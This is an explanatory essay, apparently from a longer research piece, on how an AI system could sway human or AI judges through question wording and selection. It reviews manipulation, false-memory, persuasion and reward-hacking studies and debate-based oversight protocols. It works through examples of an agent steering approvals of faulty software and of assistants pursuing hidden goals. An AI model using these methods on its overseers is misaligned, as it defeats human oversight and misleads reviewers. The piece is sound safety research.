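A wording can rank first on the proxy because it sways people or because the proxy overrates it. Suppose *s* is 0.10 SD, *r* is 0.5 and the proxy's errors are independent of the real effects. The best of 1,000 wordings then has an apparent gain of about 0.65 SD, enough for 74% approval. Its expected real gain is 0.16 SD, enough for 56% approval, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain is error.

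Some of these errors are very large. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which the small model Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last in the list as when it came first. All nine models in that research favoured the last answer to some extent, whereas people reading a list on a screen tend to favour the first. An asker that used such a model as its proxy for human judges, and could reorder the options, would put its preferred answer last and probably lose a few approvals.

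Models can also produce effects where people show none. In the 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues mention, depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that weren't statistically significant in people were significant in the simulations. An asker that used such simulations to choose wordings would waste much of its search on ones that don't affect people.

Searching harder makes this worse if the proxy's errors have heavier tails than the real effects. Among a million wordings, the top score would then almost certainly come from an error in the proxy, and the winning wording might sway people no more than one picked at random. A proxy that was accurate on ordinary questions could fail this way without anyone noticing beforehand, because the search leads to unusual wordings on which nobody has tested it. Hullman and colleagues point out more generally that agreement between a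 model and people in one setting can't rule out systematic errors in another.

This gives judges some protection, but an asker can remove much of it by testing its best candidates on people. Suppose it takes the 20 highest-scoring wordings out of 1,000, shows each to 200 judges and keeps the one with the most approvals. With *s* at 0.10 SD and *r* at 0.5, the final wording gets about 59% approval, roughly halfway between the 56% from the proxy alone and the 63% from a perfect proxy. The test takes 4,000 verdicts, which a widely used AI system that asks its users for approval could collect during its normal work.

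## Experiments in which machines steer people's answers

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a machine against a model of people and then used it to steer real people in three simple games. The results show how much of an advantage found on a model remains when the machine is used on people, but not how much wording matters, because the games contained no language.

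### An adversary trained on a model of people

In the first game, people chose between two squares on a screen in each of 100 rounds. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, which earned them a cent, or a sad one. Before each round, a program called the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply give the target more rewards.

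Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They then trained the adversary against this network, rewarding it whenever the network chose the target. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, those people chose the target in 70% of rounds.

Simulations show how the adversary steered players toward the target square. It rewarded choices of the target early on, until the player favoured it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the player was unlikely to choose that square, and so unlikely to see them. If the player strayed from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Both squares had the same total rewards, so checking the totals would not have revealed the steering.

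Against the neural network, the adversary had reached 76.4%, so about three-quarters of its gain over an even split carried over to real people. That is a much larger share than in the invented search for the best wording with a mediocre proxy, where only a quarter of the apparent gain was real. But the network had been trained on data from hundreds of people playing almost the same game, and an asker may not have such good data on how judges react to wording.

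The adversary would lose most of its advantage if its model matched the person poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of the human data. In simulation, this adversary got the network that imitated people to choose the target only 58.1% of the time. The adversary built for people got the algorithm to choose the target 55.2% of the time.

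The second game more closely resembles choosing the order of questions. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it couldn't see how anyone was responding. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people were more likely to make mistakes. Everyone saw the same mix of shapes, so the extra errors came from timing alone.

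In the third game, people could hand some of their money to the program in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the program decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and gave back nothing in the last round. Another, trained the same way but to equalise earnings, left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than random repayments did.

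### Leading questions from a chatbot

The machine does ask questions in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, a 2024 study by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Elizabeth Loftus, who ran the car-crash experiment with Palmer. Two hundred people watched a silent video of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group went straight to a memory test. The other groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which contained a false assumption. One asked about a security camera near where the robbers parked their car, although they had arrived on foot.

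| Interview before the memory test | False memories straight afterwards | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that read out the same questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also replied freely | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, averaged over participants, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of people.

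The comparison between the survey and no interview comes closest to isolating the effect of the questions. But the control group answered no questions, so the gap of about 11 points may include some effect of being questioned. A cleaner test would have given that group 25 questions without false premises. The difference between the survey and the chatbot with the same script could easily be due to chance.

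Chan and colleagues instructed the chatbot that replied freely to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When somebody said there was a camera by the car, the chatbot called the answer correct, suggested that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and praised the person's attention to detail. Its effect was about 10 points larger than the scripted chatbot's, and that difference measures false confirmation and flattery, not wording.

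False memories were as common among this chatbot's users a week later as on the first day. But ordinary forgetting nearly doubled the rate in the control group that week, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. The survey's effect shrank less, from about 11 points to 9.

A judge who can look at the evidence again is in a better position than a witness to a robbery, who has to rely on memory. Memory matters more in a long review, where a judge might answer a question about one part of a program and rely on their memory of it an hour later. A false premise in that question could then affect their verdict on something else.

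A 2025 follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, found that chatbots can also plant false memories by slipping false information into a conversation. Participants read an article and then discussed it with a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the false details also made people less confident in their correct memories. The study tested memory only immediately after the conversation. Because the chatbots stated falsehoods, it doesn't isolate the effect of wording either.

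Being questioned by a chatbot can also help witnesses remember. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* describes an experiment in which some witnesses gave a first account of an event to a carefully managed chatbot. A week later, they gave a human interviewer a fuller and more accurate account than witnesses who had not been questioned before. The experiment compared an interview with no interview, so it can't show which wording helped. But it suggests that the false premises caused the harm in the robbery study, and that an AI interviewer isn't harmful in itself.

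### Assistants with a hidden goal

Other experiments give the machine a goal and place no limits on its replies. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to imagine making a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

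The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. A manipulative one had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user ended up preferring one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, they switched in about 62% of cases with the manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results, but both are far below 62%.

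The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched. This suggests that an AI system can steer people without any training in manipulation. A goal that conflicts with theirs may be enough, in which case rules against particular tactics would miss much of the problem. User satisfaction is also a poor warning sign. For purchases, 86.8% of people found the manipulative assistant helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

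The study provides little evidence about the effect of question wording, because the assistants could argue, distract, flatter and invent facts, and they knew each person's personality traits. The decisions were also hypothetical, so a bad choice had no real consequences.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how the presentation of an AI system's answers affects people's trust in them. They gave 205 people 40 questions each, on subjects from medicine to mathematics, with the system's answer and a short explanation for each question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The explanations varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and people rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale.

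In most cases, people said the explanation was the main reason for their rating. When they did, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, at 4.53 points against 4.59. People who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling them apart, giving wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76. People also trusted wrong answers less on easy questions. These results fit the finding that wording has less effect on people who know the subject.

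This comparison varies whether the answer is right while keeping the style of presentation the same, so it shows that a good style can hide an error. It doesn't show how much changing the style affects people's trust. Fan and colleagues also ranked the styles and found that a neutral tone combined with citations or statistics did best. With the top combination, people trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. But the 126 combinations averaged only about 65 ratings each, from a total of about 8,200, so chance alone could probably produce a gap that large in one of them. Citations and statistics also add apparent facts, so they change more than the style.

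Before showing the explanations to people, Fan and colleagues had a language model rate how trustworthy each one seemed, and removed the lowest-scoring ones. This filtering resembles an asker's search through possible wordings, but they didn't test how much it raised people's trust.

### Passing remarks and long conversations

Experiments like these pay people to focus on a persuasive machine. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four weeks of normal use, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this in passing, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.

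After eight weeks, the remarks had shifted opinions by 0.034 SD. A single open conversation, in which a chatbot set out to change the person's mind, shifted them by 0.36 SD. On the proposal of $1,500 a month, the shift was equivalent to 1 percentage point of support for the remarks and 21 points for the conversation.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Despite more than 92,000 conversations, 40% of the people with a persuasive chatbot never saw it mention a basic income. An AI that asks the questions doesn't have this problem, since a judge has to read a question to answer it. But even if the whole effect came from the 60% who did see a mention, the effect on them would be only about 0.06 SD. A few passing remarks over eight weeks seem to have little effect, whether or not people notice them.

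This is encouraging, but Velez and colleagues measured opinions at the end of the eight weeks, often long after the last remark, so they would have missed a short-lived effect. Such an effect could still sway a judge who answers immediately. The chatbots in the study also used arguments, so the results don't put a direct upper limit on how much wording alone can sway people.

AI systems that argue openly can be more persuasive than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including champion debaters, in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. They also raised more money for a charity than professional fundraisers did.

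The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more. An AI system's message averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The restricted system made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

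A bare question contains few claims or none, so it lacks this advantage. The large effects in persuasion experiments are therefore a poor guide to what an asker could gain from wording alone, though they are more relevant if the asker is also allowed to attach several paragraphs of background to each question. The restricted system still moved people by nearly 10 points, but it used arguments over several turns.

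Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

It is also unclear how much an asker could gain by tailoring its wording to each judge. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had conflicting results. One large study found that personal tailoring added little and that most of the persuasive effect came from facts, while another found that messages written for someone's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

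### Judges who know what the AI system thinks

People who judge AI work often know which answer the system favours. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how this knowledge affects judges. In their main experiment, people researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

In a second experiment, described in detail in an earlier version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered each question alone, then discussed it with an older OpenAI model and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right for three of each person's four questions.

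Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75%, the model's own accuracy, by copying its answer every time. When the model's answer was wrong, people reached the right one in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it.

Half of the participants first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the other participants did, and were more often right when that answer was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not clearly higher, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy slightly less well. The researchers stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

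Neither experiment varied the wording of the questions, but both suggest that a question can influence a judge by revealing the asker's opinion. A system reveals its opinion if it asks "I think B is right; do you agree?" instead of "Is it A or B?" Like a "recommended" label, the opinion can be useful, but a judge who wants to catch the system's mistakes would do better to answer before seeing it.

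In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already had opinions of their own. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half who were sceptical. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks work. In some sessions they heard two AI debaters, and in others they heard a single AI adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it at random.

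The single adviser had a large effect in both directions.

| Judge's first answer | Answer the adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges who were right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same, right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The same, wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

An adviser arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges to abandon a right one about half the time. An adviser arguing for the right answer persuaded three-quarters of the judges who had started out wrong. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, so good and bad advice roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%.

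The benefit of debate was clear for judges with mainstream views. Sceptical judges improved under both methods, but the difference between the methods could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues varied the arguments but kept the claims the same, so neither debater could gain by rewording the question. Their result supports having an opponent answer a misleading argument, but they did not test whether an opponent would notice a misleading question.

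### Rewording questions for AI judges

The cleanest recent test of wording used AI systems as the judges. Companies increasingly have one model check another's work, so an AI system may have to sway another model before any person sees its question. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models about the same material twice, once with a positive question and once with a negative one, such as whether a text was toxic and then whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge would say "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

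Every model contradicted itself on some of the material, at rates ranging from about 6% for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to 66% for the smallest Llama model. Llama models tended to say "yes" to both forms of the question, while OpenAI's models tended to say "no" to both. Only the question changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of wording well. Some contradictions may still be random, because some models could not be set to answer the same way every time.

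Six per cent is a small share, but an asker that could choose the form of the question for each item might get the answer it wants on all of those items. Suppose it wants a text to pass as non-toxic. It would ask whether the text is non-toxic if the judge would say "yes" to both forms, and whether the text is toxic if the judge would say "no" to both. It would have to predict the judge's answers, which it could do with a copy of the judge. An asker that had to use one form for everything would gain on one kind of item and lose on the other.

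Giving the judge tools to check the facts doesn't solve the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether another AI system had completed a task. The researchers falsely told the judge, in a single added sentence, that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task.

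In one example, the task was to move 200 records to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the work because of the note. The two Claude models in the study usually did this. In 67% to 75% of the verdicts that the note made wrong, they had investigated and stated the right conclusion before deferring to the supposed expert.

The main result concerns the effect of a false claim, not of wording, but Brown and colleagues also varied the note's phrasing for one of the models. A note asserting that a fault was present had a much larger effect than one asking the judge to check for it. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and attributing the note to a named expert had more effect than attributing it to an earlier AI judge. The study didn't test questions such as "How serious is the fault in the login change?", which fall between asserting and asking.

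These findings don't transfer directly to people, because models and people react differently to changes in wording. But they suggest that an AI judge screening an asker's questions before a person sees them could let some biased wordings through.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here tested an AI system that optimized only the wording of questions put to people. Dezfouli and colleagues optimized a system to steer people's choices, but it used no words. Hwang and colleagues isolated the effect of wording, but only on models. Chan and colleagues asked people leading questions, but wrote them by hand and did not search for the most effective version.

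An experiment to fill the gap could use software releases whose quality the researchers know, half of them sound and half with a hidden fault. Each judge, a programmer, would receive the complete file on one release, answer a single yes-or-no question, and earn a bonus for being right. An AI system would write 1,000 wordings of the question. A proxy judge, trained on other programmers' answers about other releases, would rank the wordings by predicted approvals.

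People who didn't know the ranking would then remove any wording that added a fact, stated a falsehood or asked something different. The researchers could test the best of the discarded wordings separately. If those accounted for most of the gain, the asker would be swaying answers mainly by changing the question, as may have happened with "welfare".

The experiment would randomly assign judges to four groups. The first group would get a wording from an AI system told only to be clear, and the second would get one picked at random from the remaining wordings. The third would get the wording with the most predicted approvals, and the fourth the one with the fewest. Comparing the third group with the second would show how much the search gained, and comparing the third with the fourth would show how far wording could move a verdict in total.

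The number of judges needed depends on the size of the effect. The table uses the estimates for a search of 1,000 wordings and assumes that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a group with 50% approval.

| Approval with the selected wording | When to expect it | Verdicts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | Mediocre proxy, bell curve | About 1,080 |
| 63% | Perfect proxy, bell curve | About 220 |
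| 75% | Perfect proxy, heavy-tailed curve | About 55 |

Approvals could rise because the search found a clearer question rather than a manipulative one, so the test needs releases whose quality is known. Suppose half the releases are sound, and the random wordings get 60% of the sound ones and 40% of the faulty ones approved. If the selected wording gets 73% and 39% approved, overall approval rises from 50% to 56% and the judges have become better at telling good releases from bad. If it gets 66% and 46% approved, overall approval is also 56%, but the judges have only become more lenient.

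Telling these two outcomes apart would take about twice as many verdicts, nearly 9,000 across the four groups. That is fewer than half the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, although programmers cost more than ordinary survey participants. A company whose staff already approve an AI agent's work every day could collect the verdicts more cheaply by mixing test releases into the normal queue, as long as its systems didn't act on them.

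## Choosing which questions reach the judge

A judge whose answers never depended on wording could still reach the wrong verdict if someone else chose the questions. Each true answer reveals only part of the matter, and the asker chooses which part. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out in *Bayesian Persuasion* how far an asker can sway a judge who makes no mistakes.

### Sixty convictions for thirty guilty defendants

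Their example involves a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a courtroom judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation, which includes deciding "what questions to ask an expert witness", and must report the result honestly.

The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

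| Of 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

A judge who sees a result pointing to guilt knows that half of such defendants are guilty, which is just enough to convict, so 60 defendants go to prison. The judge knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, but convicting is still a reasonable response to each such result.

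The investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate. The judge is right about 70 defendants (the 30 guilty ones and the 40 who go free), but would also have been right about 70 by acquitting everyone.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose that 30 of 100 releases are sound and the other 70 have a faulty login page. An employee approves any release that is at least 50% likely to be sound. The agent may ask the employee to check one thing, and the employee always answers correctly. If the agent asks whether customers can log in, the answer is yes for all the sound releases and, say, 30 of the faulty ones, so the employee approves 60. If it asks whether the page rejects a wrong password, the answer is yes only for the sound releases, so the employee approves 30.

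If 70 of the 100 releases were sound, the employee would approve all of them without checking anything. The agent would then do best to ask only questions whose answers couldn't change the employee's mind.

A stricter judge limits the prosecutor's gain. If a share *p* of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, the prosecutor can get at most *p*/*t* of all defendants convicted, as long as *p* is below *t*. With *p* at 0.3, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that maximum from 60% to 33%. Robertson found that the prosecutor gains even when the judge minds wrongful convictions much more than wrongful acquittals, provided the prosecutor doesn't underestimate how much more. For example, a prosecutor who aimed for a 50% probability of guilt would get no convictions from a judge who required 60%.

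### What the model assumes

In the model, the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the prosecutor can't hide a disappointing result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this fits some real cases, including American prosecutors, who must by law disclose important evidence that favours the accused. They also prove that no other way of communicating with such a judge would give the prosecutor a larger gain, so the prosecutor can't raise the conviction rate above 60%.

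Unlike this judge, a company's employee can open the file and check something the agent didn't mention, which reduces the agent's control. But the employee may not know, as this judge does, how the agent chose its question. An employee who assumed the agent had picked a typical check would read too much into a "yes", and the agent's influence could then exceed the ceiling.

The prosecutor also has to know how likely the judge thinks the defendant is to be guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) drops this assumption and considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. An agent with a record of past approvals would be in a similar position.

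Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and limits the theory to people who understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally. Wording effects fall outside that theory, since a perfectly rational judge would treat equivalent wordings alike. Selecting which questions to ask can sway even a perfectly rational judge, so correcting the wording of every question would not change the prosecutor's 60% conviction rate.

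People steer debates by choosing what to put before the judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics problems before a non-expert judge. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down incorrectly, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The honest debater did better when presenting their own case than when only attacking this breakdown.

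A few correct answers can be worse than none for a judge who reasons imperfectly. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small experiment in which AI models debated questions about fictional continents, and a judge model could check a few statements against the facts. With the weaker of two judges, the dishonest debater won 18.6% of debates when the judge checked nothing and 26.1% when it could check two statements. In about 80% of the debates that this judge got wrong because of the checks, it had confirmed something true but irrelevant and then trusted the dishonest debater too much.

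The stronger judge also had a higher error rate with two checks (9.4% against 1.9%), mainly because the fact-checker had called true statements false. With 20 checks, the judge made no errors in 39 debates. Both judges chose what to check, and an asker that chose for them could presumably distract them more reliably.

### A judge who is sometimes wrong

Real judges also give wrong answers, and an asker can choose questions with that in mind. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, offers a simple model of this. It treats the people who answer questions as a function:

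*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*

Here *X* is the set of possible questions, *Y* the set of possible answers, and Δ*Y* the set of probability distributions over answers. The function returns a distribution because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Asking a question several times can correct for random mistakes, but not for mistakes people make reliably.

Irving therefore assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *e* of questions, and nobody knows which ones. The questions are drawn from a *query distribution* μ, which specifies how often each kind of question reaches the judge.

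Two wordings of the same question are different inputs, as in the original model of debate. For an asker, rewording a question until the judge gets it wrong is therefore the same as changing the subject until the judge gets something wrong.

The model leaves out some causes of human error. *H* sees one question at a time, so the order of the questions can't affect the answers. Counting the whole conversation as the question would fix this but make *X* far larger. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley objected that people also err more when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their errors in a predictable direction.

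### Why a low error rate guarantees little

Suppose people are wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, and half of those errors would help the asker. If the errors are scattered at random and the asker can predict them, it can find questions that people will get wrong in its favor, as long as it has enough questions to choose from.

| Suitable questions available to the asker | Chance that at least one gets a helpful wrong answer, if people err on 1% | If people err on 0.1% |
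|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Making the judge ten times more accurate only means that the asker has to search through ten times as many questions.

Irving makes the same point about distributions. The questions that trained debaters end up putting to people have a different distribution from the questions people normally receive. Debaters might settle on strange questions that make up less than 1% of what people are normally asked. A judge who was right about 99% of ordinary questions could then be wrong about nearly every question in an actual debate.

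A limit on how far the two distributions can differ would restore some of the guarantee, but ordinary training doesn't impose one. If no question came up more than five times as often in debates as in ordinary use, an error rate of 1% could rise to at most 5%.

Training tends to have the opposite effect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that when developers train AI systems for human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed something similar with an AI judge. They trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for solutions that a weaker model, acting as the judge, accepted. As training continued, the judge accepted more solutions while fewer of them were right. The judge stayed the same throughout, so this happened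 because the model was giving it different kinds of solutions.

### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

Irving's remedy is for debates in which one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. It gives Bob the power to replace some of the judge's answers:

1. Bob marks a set of questions, which may make up at most a fraction *e* of the query distribution.
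2. Alice and Bob debate, and the debate leads to a question for the judge.
3. If Bob has not marked that question, the judge's answer counts. If he has, Bob supplies whatever answer he likes.

This protects against false claims. Suppose Alice's claim is false and the debate would expose it if the judge never erred. The judge errs on at most a fraction *e* of questions, so Bob can mark exactly those and supply the right answers. Alice then loses, as she would before a perfect judge. The developer needs a rough idea of the number of errors but doesn't need to know which questions the judge gets wrong.

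True claims become harder to defend, because Bob can also mark questions that the judge would get right and replace the answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, Alice wins only when she has an argument that survives the loss of any fraction *e* of the answers.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions, all equally common, and *e* is 1%, so Bob may mark 100 of them. Alice claims that a new version of a search engine gives better results than the old one. If her case rests on a single comparison, Bob marks that question and she loses. But suppose she can point to 250 different searches, the judge would prefer the new results in every one, and both sides agree to go by the majority. Bob can reverse only 100 of these answers, so Alice wins with the other 150.

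The judge can compare just one pair of results instead of all 250. Alice can say how many of the unmarked searches favour the new version. As in the debate about prime numbers, the debaters can then keep halving the list until one pair is left, which takes about eight rounds.

### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob has to choose his marked questions before the argument unfolds. If he could wait to see which question the debate reached, he would mark just that one. A single question would almost never exceed his limit, and Alice could never win.

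But Bob can't write a list covering every possible question, because it would be far too long. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once both debaters know the statement under debate. During the debate, the developer can show Cliff any question and ask whether to reject it. The developer restores Cliff to the saved state each time, so Cliff can't adapt to how the debate is going. Alice and Bob both know what Cliff will do, so Alice can look for an argument that avoids the rejected questions.

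Before the debate starts, the developer draws a sample of questions from μ to check that Cliff isn't rejecting too many. If the limit is 1%, Cliff should reject no more than about 10 questions in a sample of 1,000. This check is easy to run because no person has to answer the questions.

The idea of a saved copy comes from trials by Barnes and colleagues, who used it as a remedy for ambiguous language. In one debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not, so the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air inside it, the displacement doesn't increase at all. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was attacked. The remedy lets an opponent ask a copy of the debater,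 saved before the attack, which meaning applied, and either answer exposes one bad step.

Irving concedes several problems with the overwriting rule, the most basic being that it means little until somebody chooses μ. Developers may not know how often people normally receive each kind of question. They can record which questions trained debaters ask, but would still have to assume that people are right about nearly all of them.

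The choice of μ also affects whom the rule hurts. If μ is the ordinary distribution, very unusual questions use up almost none of Bob's limit, so he can mark all of them. That stops Alice from winning with strange questions that confuse people, but it also stops her from proving a true claim about something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of AI system, if the proof needs questions that people have rarely had to answer.

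Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob may be unable to describe the set of questions that people get wrong, even if that set is small. Irving is unsure how much of the guarantee would still hold. Cliff would also have to work out a great deal before anyone knew where the argument would lead. Building up Cliff's choices during the debate might help, but different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the limit between the branches.

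### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what *e* should be. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known right answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. In some cases a team with more expertise and more time can give better answers, and comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about *e*, if the developer knows μ. If the comparison found no errors in 300 questions drawn from μ, the developer could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%, or below 0.1% if it found none in 3,000. But the comparison finds only errors that expertise and time would correct, so it misses any that come from a mistaken belief the expert team shares with the ordinary judge. In their abstract, Voudouris and colleagues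 call the cognitive and social properties of these human judgements "strikingly under-examined", so developers have little evidence for estimating how common shared errors are.

Irving's other option is to raise *e* until the debates stop making useful progress, then lower it a little. This gives the largest safety margin that still allows useful progress, but the result depends on how hard the work is, not on how often people err. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and the debates stop working at 2%, *e* will end up below 2%, which is too low. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing" but expects developers to need it for many safety settings.

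Dai also worried that Bob could erase exactly the answers that matter. Dai imagined replacing the human judge with one that always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. The debate is about one program, and every program is equally likely under μ. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can mark them all and stay within his limit. Alice then loses, even though the judge is never wrong, unless she can prove the answer without the judge's help.

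The search engine example has the same weakness. With 10,000 possible questions, Bob could mark only 100, fewer than the 250 Alice had to choose from. With a million possible questions, he could mark 10,000, including all 250 of hers. The more subjects μ covers, the more easily Bob can mark every question relevant to any one of them.

Dai's objection depends on Bob choosing after he learns what the debate is about, and Dai asked whether he does. In Irving's description of the protocol, the debate's question comes before the snapshot. Irving replied only about how to set *e* and did not address the example of the computer programs.

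Saving Cliff before Bob learns the subject of the debate would stop Bob from targeting it. But Bob would then need to predict people's errors on every subject at once, and he might use up his limit on other subjects and leave the error that Alice exploits uncorrected. A separate μ for each subject might be more practical. For a debate about search results, Bob could overwrite 1% of the questions about search results, not 1% of all questions. The developer would then have to measure people's error rate on each subject and decide which questions belong to it.

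Bob's extra power only makes it harder for Alice to win, so the objection does not show that the rule is unsafe. But Alice may win so rarely that developers lower *e* to get any use out of the debates, which would remove the protection.

### An opponent who may object

A developer could give Bob a weaker power that is much easier to build and would not require anyone to know *e* or μ. Bob could object to Alice's question before the judge answers it, and offer another question or a different wording.

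To counter selection, Bob needs the right to add a question. In the example of the faulty login pages, the agent gets 60 releases approved by asking whether customers can log in. If Bob can only veto that question, the agent will look for another one that many faulty releases pass along with the sound ones. If he can add the question about wrong passwords, the employee approves only the 30 sound releases. But Bob can also choose questions that people get wrong, so Alice needs the same right.

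Bob can counter slanted wording by offering a wording that leans the other way, since rival frames weaken each other. This works better the more wordings he tries. In the earlier illustration, an asker that tried 1,000 wordings shifted judges by 0.32 SD and raised approval from 50% to 63%. If Bob tries only ten, his best wording shifts judges by 0.15 SD in the other direction. Approval is then about 53% if judges read both versions and give them equal weight. If Bob also tries 1,000, the shifts cancel and approval stays at 50%.

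Bob therefore has to be about as good as Alice at predicting the judge. The simplest way is to use the same model for both, as Kenton and colleagues did. It may be harder to notice a slant that nobody intended, like the misunderstanding that the honest expert missed in Irving and Askell's trial.

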